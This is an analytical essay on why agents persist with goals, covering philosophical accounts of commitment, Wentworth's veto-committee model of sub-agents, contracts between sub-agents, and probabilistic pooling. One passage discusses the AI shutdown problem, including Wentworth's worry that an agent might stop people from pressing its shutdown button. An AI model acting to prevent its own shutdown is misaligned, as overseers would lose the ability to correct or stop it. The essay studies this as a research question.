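Suppose that on Monday a man has the persistent goal that his shed be painted. On Tuesday he tries, but rain washes the paint off. He believes neither that the shed is painted nor that it never will be, so he still has the goal and a reason to try again. On Wednesday painting bores him and a friend invites him to go sailing, but he still has the goal, because boredom is not one of the grounds for dropping it. On Thursday the shed burns down, and he may drop the goal because he now believes the shed will never be painted.

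The definition implies that someone with a persistent goal will not give up after one failed attempt. But suppose the man's neighbour was in exactly the same state of mind on Monday and gave up on Wednesday to go sailing. Under this definition, the neighbour never had a persistent goal. Because the definition stipulates persistence, it distinguishes the two men by what they went on to do and cannot explain why one of them continued.

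The formula is also too strict for most human purposes, since people reasonably drop goals that become too demanding. Cohen and Levesque therefore let a goal depend on a further condition, *q*, so that the agent can drop the goal when it stops believing *q*. For example, *q* might be that the man plans to sell the house, if that is his only reason for wanting the shed painted. But if *q* is "I still want it painted", the commitment lasts exactly as long as the want and adds nothing to it. Anyone who thinks commitment is more than wanting has to say which conditions can serve as *q*, because the logic does not specify them.

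The logic also doesn't describe the want that loses. It defines an agent's goals as whatever holds in all the futures the agent has chosen, so they cannot conflict. If Bob chooses to eat the chicken, his wish to spare the animal is not among his goals, however bad he feels. Designers of software agents have since decided for themselves how steady an agent's intentions should be, writing some programs that reconsider their intentions whenever a higher-priority goal becomes available and others that keep the intentions they have.

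### Korsgaard on the combat model

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raises a deeper objection, that explaining conduct by a contest between wants leaves out the person. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008), she attributes to David Hume a "combat model", in which reason and passion are independent sources of motivation that fight for control. She prefers a "constitutional model", which she finds in Plato and Kant. In this model, appetite makes proposals and reason decides on them, much as different offices in a state have different jobs.

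Her argument begins with what makes an act a person's own. Suppose a man's thirst and reason conflict, thirst wins, and he drinks. On the combat model, she argues, a force in him has produced a movement, but he has not yet done anything. The drinking is his act only if it comes from him as a whole, through a constitution that settles how his parts reach a decision. Similarly, a nation makes a decision through a vote in its parliament, not through one army's victory in a civil war.

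A competition theorist can reply that nothing is missing. The man's wants are his own, and choosing a drink may just consist in the strongest of them moving him in the ordinary way. A sneeze is different because it would have happened whatever he wanted. The comparison with parliament also gives the theorist some support, because the larger side wins there too. The result counts as the nation's decision because a rule gives votes that standing, and "act on the strongest want" could be such a rule. Korsgaard needs to show that it is the wrong kind of rule, which takes more than pointing out that one side won.

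In his 2005 essay, Bratman argues that the attitudes that represent an agent's standpoint are those that tie her thought and action together over time. The one-glass policy does this across many dinners, while valuing a second glass just this once organises only the present moment, so the policy has the better claim to represent her standpoint. However, if the policy has this authority because it ties her thought and action together over time, the authority cannot also be the original explanation of why the policy lasts.

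The other half of Korsgaard's argument bears directly on persistence. Suppose a woman decides to write a letter but is ready to drop it for any desire that comes along. Her decision then makes no difference to what she does, since she will write only until another desire turns up. Korsgaard argues that a will ready to yield to any new desire is no will, so willing something means being committed to carrying on despite at least some later desires. On this view, the agent with chatter in *The Dynamics of Action* would be an extreme case of having no will.

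The claim implies that a will must withstand some new desires, but not which ones or for how long. One might object that people act on impulse, but the claim allows for this. A man who snatches a child out of the road may have had no commitment to anything a second earlier, yet he would not have stopped to scratch an itch, so he was not ready to yield to just any desire.

Withstanding new desires does not require a will, either. Revelle's simulated agents and Richman's mice both acted in bouts despite competing wants, and few people would credit either with a constitution in Korsgaard's sense. So steady pursuit is weak evidence that an agent has committed itself. Even if both halves of the argument succeed, they establish only what counts as willing. On this account, a person who drops every project at the first distraction has failed to will, but the account does not predict which people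 will fail.

### One more want, or a bargain

The competition theorist can also accept that people have commitments and try to explain them in terms of wants. One proposal is that a person who makes a resolution also has a strong desire to be resolute. A smoker may prefer giving up soon to never giving up, and still prefer smoking each cigarette to going without it, because he could always give up after the next one. If he resolves to stop on 1 March and strongly wants to keep his resolutions, smoking on 2 March frustrates a want that quitting later cannot satisfy.

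Holton suspects that this want would have to be so strong as to be a fetish. His main objection is that keeping a resolution feels like a struggle, whereas a stronger desire should prevail without effort. He cites evidence that pulse and blood pressure rise in people who are controlling their emotions or thoughts. But he concedes that choosing between attractive dishes on a menu can also be a struggle, even though it involves no resolution, and he mentions evidence that the two kinds of effort have similar effects. The feeling of effort therefore does not show whether a resolution or a stronger desire explains why someone persists.

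The commitment might instead be a coalition of wants that forms around a plan. By Thursday, the woman who is going to see her sister has paid for her ticket and turned down a dinner. She now wants to avoid wasting the money and disappointing her sister, and these wants may get her to the station even if she no longer feels like going. Bratman's theory helps explain how the coalition forms, because plans are useful in letting people arrange other things around them. Much of an intention's apparent force may therefore come from wants that the intention itself has created.

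Or the commitment might be a bargain of Ainslie's kind, sustained by precedent. Holton thinks this bargain requires a smoker to believe that resisting this cigarette means quitting for good and smoking it means never quitting, and he doubts that a reasonable smoker could believe this. Many smokers quit only after several failures, and later cigarettes may be harder to refuse than the first. But Ainslie does not need such strong beliefs. In the earlier example of ten choices, it was enough if resisting today raised the chance of resisting each later time by a little over half.

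Bratman's criticism in "Planning and Temptation" was more basic. He objected to treating a person as a series of short-lived agents who bargain with one another, and he doubted that a precedent gives anyone a reason to resist. If drinking tonight is only a sign that a man will drink tomorrow, then abstaining tonight gives him encouraging evidence about tomorrow without making tomorrow any better, and it would be a mistake to abstain for the sake of that evidence.

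The dispute resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and has put $1 million in a second box only if it predicted that you would take the second box alone. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. Yet people who take only the second box can expect to find the million there. Those who favour taking both say that choosing only the second box is a sign that it contains the million but does not cause the million to be there.

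Ainslie (2007) replies in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* that in self-control the person is his own predictor. Abstaining tonight affects his faith in the rule tomorrow, so it is both a sign that he will abstain tomorrow and one of the causes. This answers Bratman's objection if people really do consult their record in this way, so the question becomes one of fact rather than rationality.

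The evidence is unclear. Ainslie asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, and they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He concludes that people notice little about how their own willpower works, but their answers would also make sense if precedents mattered less than he thinks. In related experiments, Monterosso and colleagues (2002) misled players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma about what their partners had done. False news of a defection disrupted cooperation more, and for longer, than false news of cooperation disrupted a run of defections. Ainslie sees the same asymmetry in willpower, where one lapse does more harm than one success does good, but people may not respond to their own lapses as they do to a partner's defections.

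Ainslie objects that his rivals assume what needs explaining. He rejects both the idea that choices persist by inertia until new information arrives and the idea of a will that stands above motives and gives them orders. In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, he compares the self to Adam Smith's unseen hand, an order that emerges from a market without anyone imposing it, and the will to the "will" of a nation. If he is right, Korsgaard's constitution may be real and still rest on a bargain, just as political constitutions last partly because their parties expect to lose by breaking them.

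### Cases that could separate the views

Ainslie argues that experimenters cannot control people's predictions of their own behavior by changing external rewards, so he uses thought experiments. In one, from his colleague John Monterosso, an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Resisting today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Ainslie's lecture audiences agreed that she had no reason to resist in either version, and he infers that resisting matters only as a precedent.

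The case counts against the view that a resolution binds whether or not keeping it serves its purpose, but not against Bratman's view. A smoker whose future was already fixed would have little to regret about one cigarette, so on his theory, too, she could smoke it.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) separates the two views more clearly. A rich person offers a woman a large sum if she intends to drink a disgusting but harmless toxin. A brain scan will check her intention, and if she passes, she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. By Bratman's test of regret, she should not drink, since she would be glad afterwards to have skipped it. If she foresees this, it is hard to see how she could form the intention. Ainslie thinks she can form it by staking the credibility of her future intentions, which she would then damage by not drinking. Most of his listeners said at first that she would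 have no reason to drink once she had the money. That favours Bratman, although Ainslie puts more weight on their discomfort with either answer.

A more direct test would be whether a pursuit continues after the want behind it has gone. Holton says it can, because an intention may move someone to act even when the desire that gave rise to it is gone. He bases this on what intentions are like, not on an experiment. The nearest results in the earlier sections do not test it. The students who expected payment and then left their jigsaws unfinished may have lost the want to finish, but nobody recorded whether they had ever intended to.

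An experimenter could ask hungry volunteers to consider cooking a meal for the freezer that evening. Half would privately decide to do it, and half would only rate how much they wanted to. The experimenter would then feed everyone, which would remove their hunger but not their reason to have a meal in the freezer. If those who had decided to cook did so more often than others who had wanted to just as much, the decision would have carried over something that the want did not. Keeping the decision private and without any money at stake would prevent other wants from combining to support it.

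That result would not rule out Ainslie's explanation, because the volunteers might be protecting their confidence in their own decisions. To test this, the experimenter could tell some of them that they would never face a similar choice again. If deciding then made no difference, the forecast probably caused the original effect. If it still made a difference, Ainslie could say that they had staked their credibility on decisions in general, as he says of an actor who commits himself to a frightening toboggan run. To make his theory testable here, he would have to say in advance how widely a broken decision damages a person's trust in the next one.

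## A committee whose members can each veto a change

People also stay with what they have when they have made no resolution, because nothing on offer seems better. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the artificial intelligence researcher John Wentworth builds a model of the divided agent around this kind of persistence. His example is an agent that has one pizza at a time and sometimes gets a chance to swap it. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers mushroom and pepperoni together to either alone. It won't swap mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom.

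Economists already had a rule of this kind. According to *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), Bewley (2002) assumed that a person with incomplete preferences gives up a default option only for something they prefer to it. Wentworth adds a description of an internal structure that would produce such a rule.

### Keeping either pizza without going in circles

The pizza agent isn't willing to swap mushroom and pepperoni back and forth for nothing. An agent that valued them equally would be, so giving the two the same utility doesn't correctly describe this agent.

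In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) gives a sharper test of whether someone is indifferent between two options. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

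Suppose the pizza agent has such a gap. It prefers mushroom with an olive to plain mushroom, but it won't swap pepperoni for either of them, or either of them for pepperoni. Pepperoni would then need the same utility as both, which is impossible because mushroom with an olive must have a higher utility than plain mushroom.

Yet nobody can take this agent's money the way the dealer took the stamp collector's, because it swaps only for something it prefers, and its preferences, unlike hers, never lead in a circle back to something it has given up. Wentworth calls preferences without circles "consistent".

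One could still assign numbers that only have to be consistent with the preferences the agent has, such as 1 for pepperoni and 2 for mushroom, or the reverse. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. He thinks it misdescribes the agent, because it implies that the missing preference exists but hasn't been discovered. There may be nothing to discover beyond the agent's tendency to keep what it has.

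### Unanimous consent

Wentworth's alternative is a committee of two sub-agents, each with an ordinary utility function. One cares only whether the pizza has pepperoni, and the other only whether it has mushroom.

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni member | Utility for the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Either member can veto a swap that would lower its own utility. The committee accepts a swap from cheese to mushroom because the mushroom member gains and the pepperoni member loses nothing. The mushroom member vetoes a swap from mushroom to pepperoni because its utility would fall from 1 to 0, and the pepperoni member vetoes the reverse swap for the same reason. Every swap between these pizzas that the committee accepts raises the sum of the two utilities, so no series of accepted swaps can return it to the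 pizza it started with.

The same construction works for any consistent preferences over a finite number of options. Each member supplies one dimension of a space, and each option is a point in that space. The agent prefers one option to another exactly when no member would veto switching to it. The order dimension is the smallest number of dimensions that makes this possible. An agent with a complete ranking has an order dimension of 1, so a utility function is a committee with one member. The pizza agent has an order dimension of 2. If it also wanted a third topping and could not rank any of the three against another, it would need three members. An agent with infinitely many options might need infinitely many members.

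### Where the agent has been

Wentworth also uses the committee to describe path dependence, in which an agent's current preferences depend on how it reached its present state. He imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences contradict each other unless "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" count as different states. An observer sees the same city in both cases, and the difference is a hidden state inside the traveller. The traveller cannot move directly from one of these states to the other, and so has no occasion to prefer one.

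Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Suppose a market contains 5 apples and 2 oranges. Ann values every fruit at 1, while Ben values apples at 1 and oranges at 2. An outsider offers 3 apples for the 2 oranges. If Ann owns everything, the trade would raise her utility from 7 to 8, so she accepts. If Ben owns everything, the trade would lower his utility from 9 to 8, so he refuses. The market holds the same fruit in both cases, but whether it accepts the trade depends on who became rich earlier.

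An agent's hidden state carries over from one choice to the next. An earlier choice or accident put the agent in that state, and the members' vetoes keep it there. A woman who would have accepted a job in either Leeds or Bristol may take the Leeds job because that offer came first, and then turn down Bristol, without ever having ranked the two.

But adding hidden states can make almost any behaviour look consistent. If "stamp A, 30 cents poorer" is a different state from "stamp A at the start", the stamp collector never returns to the same state. Her preferences are then not circular, and a committee could represent her even while the dealer kept taking her money. We can therefore learn little about an agent from the theorem until we specify which differences between states matter to it.

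### The contract that would end the vetoes

Wentworth later withdrew the claim that nothing is wrong with such an agent. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the argument that changed his mind. A committee with vetoes avoids certain losses, but it passes up gains that every member would welcome.

Their example is a committee consisting of themselves, with these utilities:

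| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so their committee can fail to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

David and John can remedy this by signing a contract, before any offers arrive, in which each gives up a veto. Suppose they eat together once a week. Half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives David an average utility of 2 and John 1.5. If both waive them, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages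 rise to 2.5 and 2.

This simple contract fails if the offers are lopsided. Suppose David and John start with mushroom in only a quarter of the weeks and with anchovy in the rest. Keeping the vetoes would give David 2.5 and John 1.25, while waiving both would give David 2.25 and John 2.5. David would therefore refuse to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract partly random. John always waives his veto, and a single draw at signing decides whether David waives his, with a probability of one third. On average, they gain anchovy in a quarter of the weeks and give it up for pepperoni in another quarter, so the expected amount of anchovy stays at three quarters. The remaining quarter shifts from mushroom to pepperoni. David's expected utility rises to 2.75 and John's to 1.5.

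The trick works whenever the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Making the agent more likely to swap A for C makes C more common, and making it more likely to swap C for B makes C less common. With the right pair of probabilities, the agent therefore ends up with C exactly as often as before, but with B more often and A less often.

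The members have a reason to sign further contracts as long as any strong incompleteness remains. Once none is left, the agent's choices fit a utility function. Suppose the agent has no preference between mushroom and anchovy but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Without strong incompleteness, it must also have a preference between pepperoni and anchovy. It cannot prefer anchovy to pepperoni, because it would then prefer anchovy to mushroom too, so it prefers pepperoni to anchovy. The same reasoning sorts all the options into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a strict order between groups. A utility function can then assign each group its own number, with higher numbers for preferred groups.

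In the lopsided example, either result of the draw is enough to give the committee a utility function. If David waives his veto, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy stay unranked, but both now beat mushroom, so they can have the same utility. Wentworth and Lorell allow a utility maximiser to refuse swaps between options of equal utility because it may need a small incentive to move. By that standard, Wentworth's original agent with four pizzas was already a utility maximiser, and only something like the olive makes it strongly incomplete.

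### What would keep the contract in force

David and John both expect to gain when they sign the contract, but one of them will want to cancel it as soon as the draw is over. If David has to waive his veto, his average falls to 2.25, below the 2.5 he had without a contract. If he keeps it, they eat anchovy every week and John gets 1, less than the 1.25 he had before.

The argument assumes that he can't. It derives a complete ranking from members with fixed aims, but the ranking lasts only as long as the contract, and nothing in their utilities makes the contract last. Courts and reputations can hold two friends to an agreement, but parts of one mind would need something else to enforce it, such as the fear of setting a precedent that Ainslie relies on in bargains between a person's successive interests.

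Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other gaps. One is that their committee members are short-sighted when they trade, yet sign contracts purely for the sake of the future. When trading, they take any pizza they like better and never trade down in order to trade up later. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process could supply the foresight by shaping a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

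If the members do look ahead, the value of a pizza depends on what they can trade it for. If many vegetarians were offering sausage for mushroom, David and John would want mushroom so that they could trade it. Mushroom would become less valuable to them as the time for trading ran out, or if they learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they had thought. A contract would then have to set a policy that responds to such changes, instead of a fixed list of waived vetoes.

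The members may also disagree about which offers to expect. In the lopsided example, if David thinks that they will start with mushroom in only one week in twenty, he expects to lose about 0.22 from the contract, so he won't sign. Bets or insurance between the members might still make an agreement possible, but Wentworth and Lorell do not work out how.

They also predict that if contracts can turn a group of traders into a single utility maximiser, someone could earn money by arranging them. They report that most economists think no single utility function summarises most real markets. Either someone could still make a great deal of money by designing the contracts, or real groups face obstacles that the model leaves out. The costs of negotiating and enforcing agreements are obvious candidates, and parts of a mind may face similar obstacles.

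### Whether an agent has to complete its preferences

Thornley had already argued that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid ending up with something worse than they could have had. Suppose that an agent can either take mushroom with an olive or go on to a choice between pepperoni and plain mushroom. Its preferences allow it to go on and then take plain mushroom, which is worse than the mushroom with an olive it turned down. Thornley points out that it can instead follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it takes the pepperoni. The policy never requires it to act against a preference, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can work out how it would respond to them.

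Under this policy, the agent remembers rejected options from one choice to the next. Its later choices become more predictable, although its preferences have not changed.

The policy protects against losses, but the contract argument is about missed gains. If the agent has plain mushroom and can get an olive only by way of pepperoni, a veto committee refuses the pepperoni and never gets the olive. Thornley agrees that the veto rule fails here, but he blames the rule, not the incomplete preferences. An agent that looks ahead needs no contract, because it will accept the pepperoni to get the olive. If the agent doesn't look ahead, it won't notice what it missed and so has no reason to change. Thornley grants that a designer who looks ahead might still complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't.

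Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes this with a rule under which an agent compares whole plans. The agent may follow any plan its preferences allow, as long as that plan was not already worse than another available one. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen, and that it can keep the gaps in its preferences.

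In the weeks when the two kinds of offer are equally common, accepting both swaps gives David and John 2.5 and 2, while refusing both gives them 2 and 1.5. An agent that followed Petersen's rule would therefore never plan to refuse both. It could accept both, accept only anchovy or accept only pepperoni. The only plan it would rule out is keeping whatever it has, which is the behaviour that Wentworth set out to explain. The two sides agree on this, but they disagree about whether an agent that plans in this way still has incomplete preferences.

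It also matters how an agent without separate members should compare the plans. In any given week, an agent that refuses both swaps gets mushroom when it could have had anchovy, or anchovy when it could have had pepperoni. It has no preference in either case, so it can never identify a week in which refusing made it worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes refusing acceptable. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it does not, because a rational agent must prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. If they are right, there is a case for waiving the vetoes even without a David and a John who each expect to gain.

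### A plan or a preference

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the rule only makes the agent complete its preferences at the start, when it picks a plan. From then on, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that match the plan. Petersen replied that an agent can pick something without preferring it. Offered plain mushroom, mushroom with an olive, and pepperoni, an agent may take the pepperoni today and the mushroom with an olive tomorrow, which it would not do if it preferred pepperoni.

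Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will get there, but it hasn't come to prefer hay to water. It keeps going because it has a plan. Richman's mice also kept pursuing one thing for a while, but a pattern of brain activity sustained each bout, whereas Petersen assumes that the plan sustains the mule's pursuit.

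Petersen does find that repeated choices can narrow what an agent is free to do when it turns out to have more options than it knew. Suppose it chooses pepperoni over mushroom with an olive, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap the pepperoni for plain mushroom. It has to refuse, because it has already turned down something better than plain mushroom. An observer would think it preferred pepperoni to plain mushroom, but it doesn't.

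He proves that this narrowing has a limit. If the options fall into separate groups, with each option ranked against everything in its group and nothing outside it, the agent can always choose between the best options of each group. For example, it would always be free to choose either pepperoni or mushroom with an olive. But David and John's pizzas don't form such groups, because cheese and sausage are ranked against everything, while mushroom and anchovy are not ranked against each other. So the limit doesn't apply to the example that started the argument, though the proof that incomplete preferences need not lead to losses still does.

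Much of the interest in these gaps comes from the problem of building AI agents that let people shut them down. Thornley suggests that an agent with no preference about when it shuts down has no reason to spend resources on preventing or hastening shutdown. Wentworth worries that such an agent would resemble a committee of two, in which one member wants the shutdown button pressed and the other doesn't. If the members struck a deal, the agent might press the button in some situations and stop people from pressing it in others.

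Thornley developed the proposal further in 2025. He suggested training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, and defined having no preference as choosing at random. Wentworth's pizza agent, which also has no preference, always keeps what it has. So whether an agent with no preference keeps what it has or switches depends on the rule it follows in that case, and Thornley and Wentworth assume different rules.

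Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem calls for measures of this kind. He argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs more assumptions and evidence, and that the technical solutions make agents perform much worse. One of his examples is his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. Thorstad distinguishes what the dog prefers in general from what it prefers given a request. A preference that depends on a request can be complete and stay the same throughout the walk, so an agent can give way when asked without having gaps in its preferences or a committee.

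### Whether the members are real

According to Wentworth's theorem, a committee can reproduce an agent's choices. Wentworth goes further and suggests that the theorem offers a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain many sub-agents with competing wants. He would bet that a future AI able to read preferences from a complete scan of a human brain would find several negotiating optimisers rather than one, though he doubts that either picture is complete.

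The theorem gives little support for that bet, because very different committees can make the same choices. The pizza agent's two members could be replaced by two who each rank a pizza with both toppings first. After that, one prefers pepperoni, then mushroom, then cheese, and the other prefers mushroom, then pepperoni, then cheese. This committee would accept and refuse exactly the same swaps as the original, even though each original member cared about only one topping and each new member likes both. So whether the agent still wants pepperoni while it is eating mushroom depends on which committee it has.

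The number of members depends on how the agent's preferences are represented. For pepperoni, mushroom and mushroom with an olive, Wentworth's construction needs two members. The theorem Petersen uses includes one member for each way of completing the agent's preferences. That makes five, since pepperoni can rank above both mushroom options, below both, between them or level with either. Petersen says his results don't rely on sub-agents. He considers building a group out of several agents different from building a single agent whose preferences have gaps.

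One reader of *Why Subagents?* asked whether a majority of sub-agents might be enough to carry a decision in a real mind. Another suggested counting only the sub-agents strong enough to block the decision, so that the ones counted look like a committee that needs unanimity. That makes the model fit more cases, but it also makes it almost true by definition, because any want that loses is not counted as a member for that decision.

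Wentworth left open how the committee should handle uncertainty, but earlier work had partly answered this. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, showed that incomplete preferences between gambles correspond to a set of ways of calculating expected utility, and that the agent prefers a gamble when all of them favour it. A committee member with ordinary beliefs and wants would use a single set of probabilities and a single set of utilities. Under the weaker of Nau's two sets of assumptions, only one of the calculations has to take this form. He needs a stronger assumption to ensure that they all do.

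Unanimity also has odd results when members judge gambles by their average payoff. Suppose a coin toss will either give the pepperoni member 3 units and take 1 from the mushroom member, or do the reverse. Each expects to gain 1, so both approve the toss, although the member who lost would have vetoed either result on its own. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends a principle that rules this out. It says that an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. For agents with enough gaps in their preferences, the principle conflicts with a standard axiom that expected utility satisfies, and the paper recommends giving up the axiom. An agent that followed this advice could not be a committee of members who each maximise expected utility.

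The contract argument also implies that a committee can look like a single agent from outside. Suppose David has waived his veto and the committee ranks all five pizzas. One utility function now describes the committee's choices, but David still values anchovy at 3 and pepperoni at 2, so he loses a little every time the committee trades anchovy for pepperoni. A complete ranking is therefore only weak evidence that an agent has no parts, just as gaps in its preferences are only weak evidence that it has them.

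### What the committee explains

Wentworth does derive one kind of persistence. If the members have fixed aims and must all agree to any change, the agent will keep its present state when no alternative suits everyone. Agents with the same members can therefore settle in different states because they started in different ones. This explains how a choice can last without a ranking to support it, which none of the theories based on the strength of wants explains.

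While the agent eats mushroom, the pepperoni member still wants pepperoni, as it shows by approving at once if someone offers both toppings. But this want persists only because the member's row of numbers never changes, however long the want goes unmet, and Wentworth gives no reason why the numbers should stay the same. Atkinson and Birch at least had an equation for how an unmet want grows.

At Christmas dinner, Bob must eat the chicken or refuse it, and the committee model predicts his choice only if one option counts as the current state. If the current state is an empty plate, the vegan member vetoes eating. If it is going along with the family, the family member vetoes refusing. Suppose he eats. A donation to the animal charity would please the vegan member, but a member who cares about money would veto it both before and after dinner, however much the vegan member stood to gain. As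 a single agent with a square-root utility function, Bob donated only after eating. A veto committee cannot make amends that leave any member worse off unless its members first agree to waive some vetoes or weigh their aims against one another.

An undivided agent can also keep what it has because switching takes effort. If the effort of swapping pizzas lowers a utility maximiser's utility by 1, it will keep whichever of two equally good pizzas it is holding. An experimenter could distinguish this from the pizza agent's gap by adding olives to the pizza the agent turned down. If each olive adds 0.3 to its utility, the utility maximiser will swap at the fourth. A pepperoni member who doesn't care about olives will veto the swap however many are added. The experimenter still couldn't conclude that the agent is a committee, because a single agent with a gap between the two pizzas would also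 refuse if it followed Bewley's rule.

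## Sub-agents that pool their aims and compete for attention

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) describe a divided agent whose parts all influence what it does, some more than others. This differs from a committee with vetoes, where a member can block a change but cannot outweigh anyone. Lee and colleagues developed the theory mainly for neural networks such as language models, but they mean it to cover people too, whose parts might be desires to eat, sleep and play.

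### Wants as probabilities

In this theory, each part of an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes. Lee and colleagues take the idea from active inference, in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it predicts. A part therefore gives a high probability to the outcomes it favours. For example, a part that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing itself stroke one.

A part's welfare is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it gave the outcome a probability of 0.9, it scores −0.11, and if it gave the outcome 0.03, it scores −3.51. To find what the whole agent does, one multiplies the parts' probabilities for each outcome, after raising each to the power of that part's weight:

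- P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to 1. Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the parts' probabilities.

Lee and colleagues chose logarithms because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of their training text. Many networks also turn their final scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, so adding the scores of several components has the same effect as the formula.

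If any part with a positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, the product is zero and the whole never chooses that outcome. This would be a veto like those in Wentworth's committee, though it applies to outcomes rather than changes. The main theorems assume that every part gives every outcome a nonzero probability, so no part has an absolute veto.

### When every part gains

Suppose a woman is choosing between a holiday in the mountains, in a city or by the sea. One part of her gives these options probabilities of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, and another gives them 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90. If the two parts have equal weight, the geometric mean is √(0.07 × 0.03) = 0.046 for both the mountains and the city, and 0.90 for the sea. Rescaling the three values to sum to 1 raises the sea to 0.908.

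A part gains from pooling if its expected score is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own. The first part's expected score rises from −0.386 to −0.381. The second part's does too, because its numbers in the table are the same as the first's with the mountains and the city swapped.

| First part (mountains, city, sea) | Pooled probabilities | Score alone | Score in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
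| 0.07, 0.03, 0.90 | 0.046, 0.046, 0.908 | −0.386 | −0.381 |
| 0.075, 0.025, 0.90 | 0.044, 0.044, 0.912 | −0.381 | −0.372 |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.183, 0.183, 0.634 | −0.898 | −0.966 |
| 0.28, 0.12, 0.60 | 0.190, 0.190, 0.621 | −0.917 | −0.961 |

Pooling makes the mountains less likely than the first part would have made them. Some of that probability goes to the sea, which the part likes better, and the rest goes to the city, which it likes less. In the top row, the probability of the sea rises by 0.0076 and that of the city by 0.0162. The part gains log(0.90/0.07) = 2.55 for each unit of probability moved to the sea and loses only log(0.07/0.03) = 0.85 for each unit moved to the city. It therefore gains 0.019 from the shift to the sea and loses 0.014 from the shift to the city.

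In the third row, each unit moved to the sea gains the part only 0.69 and each unit moved to the city loses it 1.10, so the part gains 0.024 from the first shift and loses 0.091 from the second. These two parts also disagree more sharply about the mountains and the city, by 3 to 1 instead of 7 to 3. The second and fourth rows swap the ratios, and both parts still gain when the sea has 0.90 and lose when it has 0.60. Whether they gain or lose here therefore depends on how strongly they share the aim of going to the sea.

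With only two outcomes, there is no shared third option to compensate the parts. If *x*ᵢ is the probability that a part gives to the mountains and *x* is the pooled probability, the part's gain is

- (*x* − *x*ᵢ) × log(*x*ᵢ/(1 − *x*ᵢ))

The pooled probability always lies between those of the two parts. If the parts give the mountains probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the pooled probability is 0.786, so the less keen part gains 0.075 and the keener part loses 0.250. If they give the mountains 0.9 and 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.6 and both lose. Bob's wish to spare the chicken and his wish to please his family therefore cannot both gain if his only options are to eat it or refuse it. They might both gain if he could also choose a nut roast and both strongly favoured it.

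Lee and colleagues also prove that simple averaging can never benefit every part, however many outcomes there are. Averaging probabilities is equivalent to picking one part at random, in proportion to the weights, and letting it decide. In the top row of the table, averaging would give 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The sea becomes no more likely, and each part's score falls to −0.403. An average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average. The weighted average of the parts' gains is therefore negative, so at least one part must lose.

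With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every part of a group of any size. In the proof, all the parts share a strong aim, as in the holiday example. Each also has a minor private aim that the others nearly rule out, so pooling makes the private outcomes very unlikely and the shared one almost certain. But for some groups, such as those whose parts each strongly favour a different outcome, no choice of weights benefits every part.

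### What a gain amounts to

Alone, the woman's first part scores −0.386 because it would still go to the mountains or the city on a tenth of its holidays. If it always went to the sea, it would score −0.105, far better than it does in the pool. The part gains from pooling because the pool makes it more single-minded, but it could have become more single-minded without a partner. So the theorem gives us little reason to expect parts to stay together for mutual benefit.

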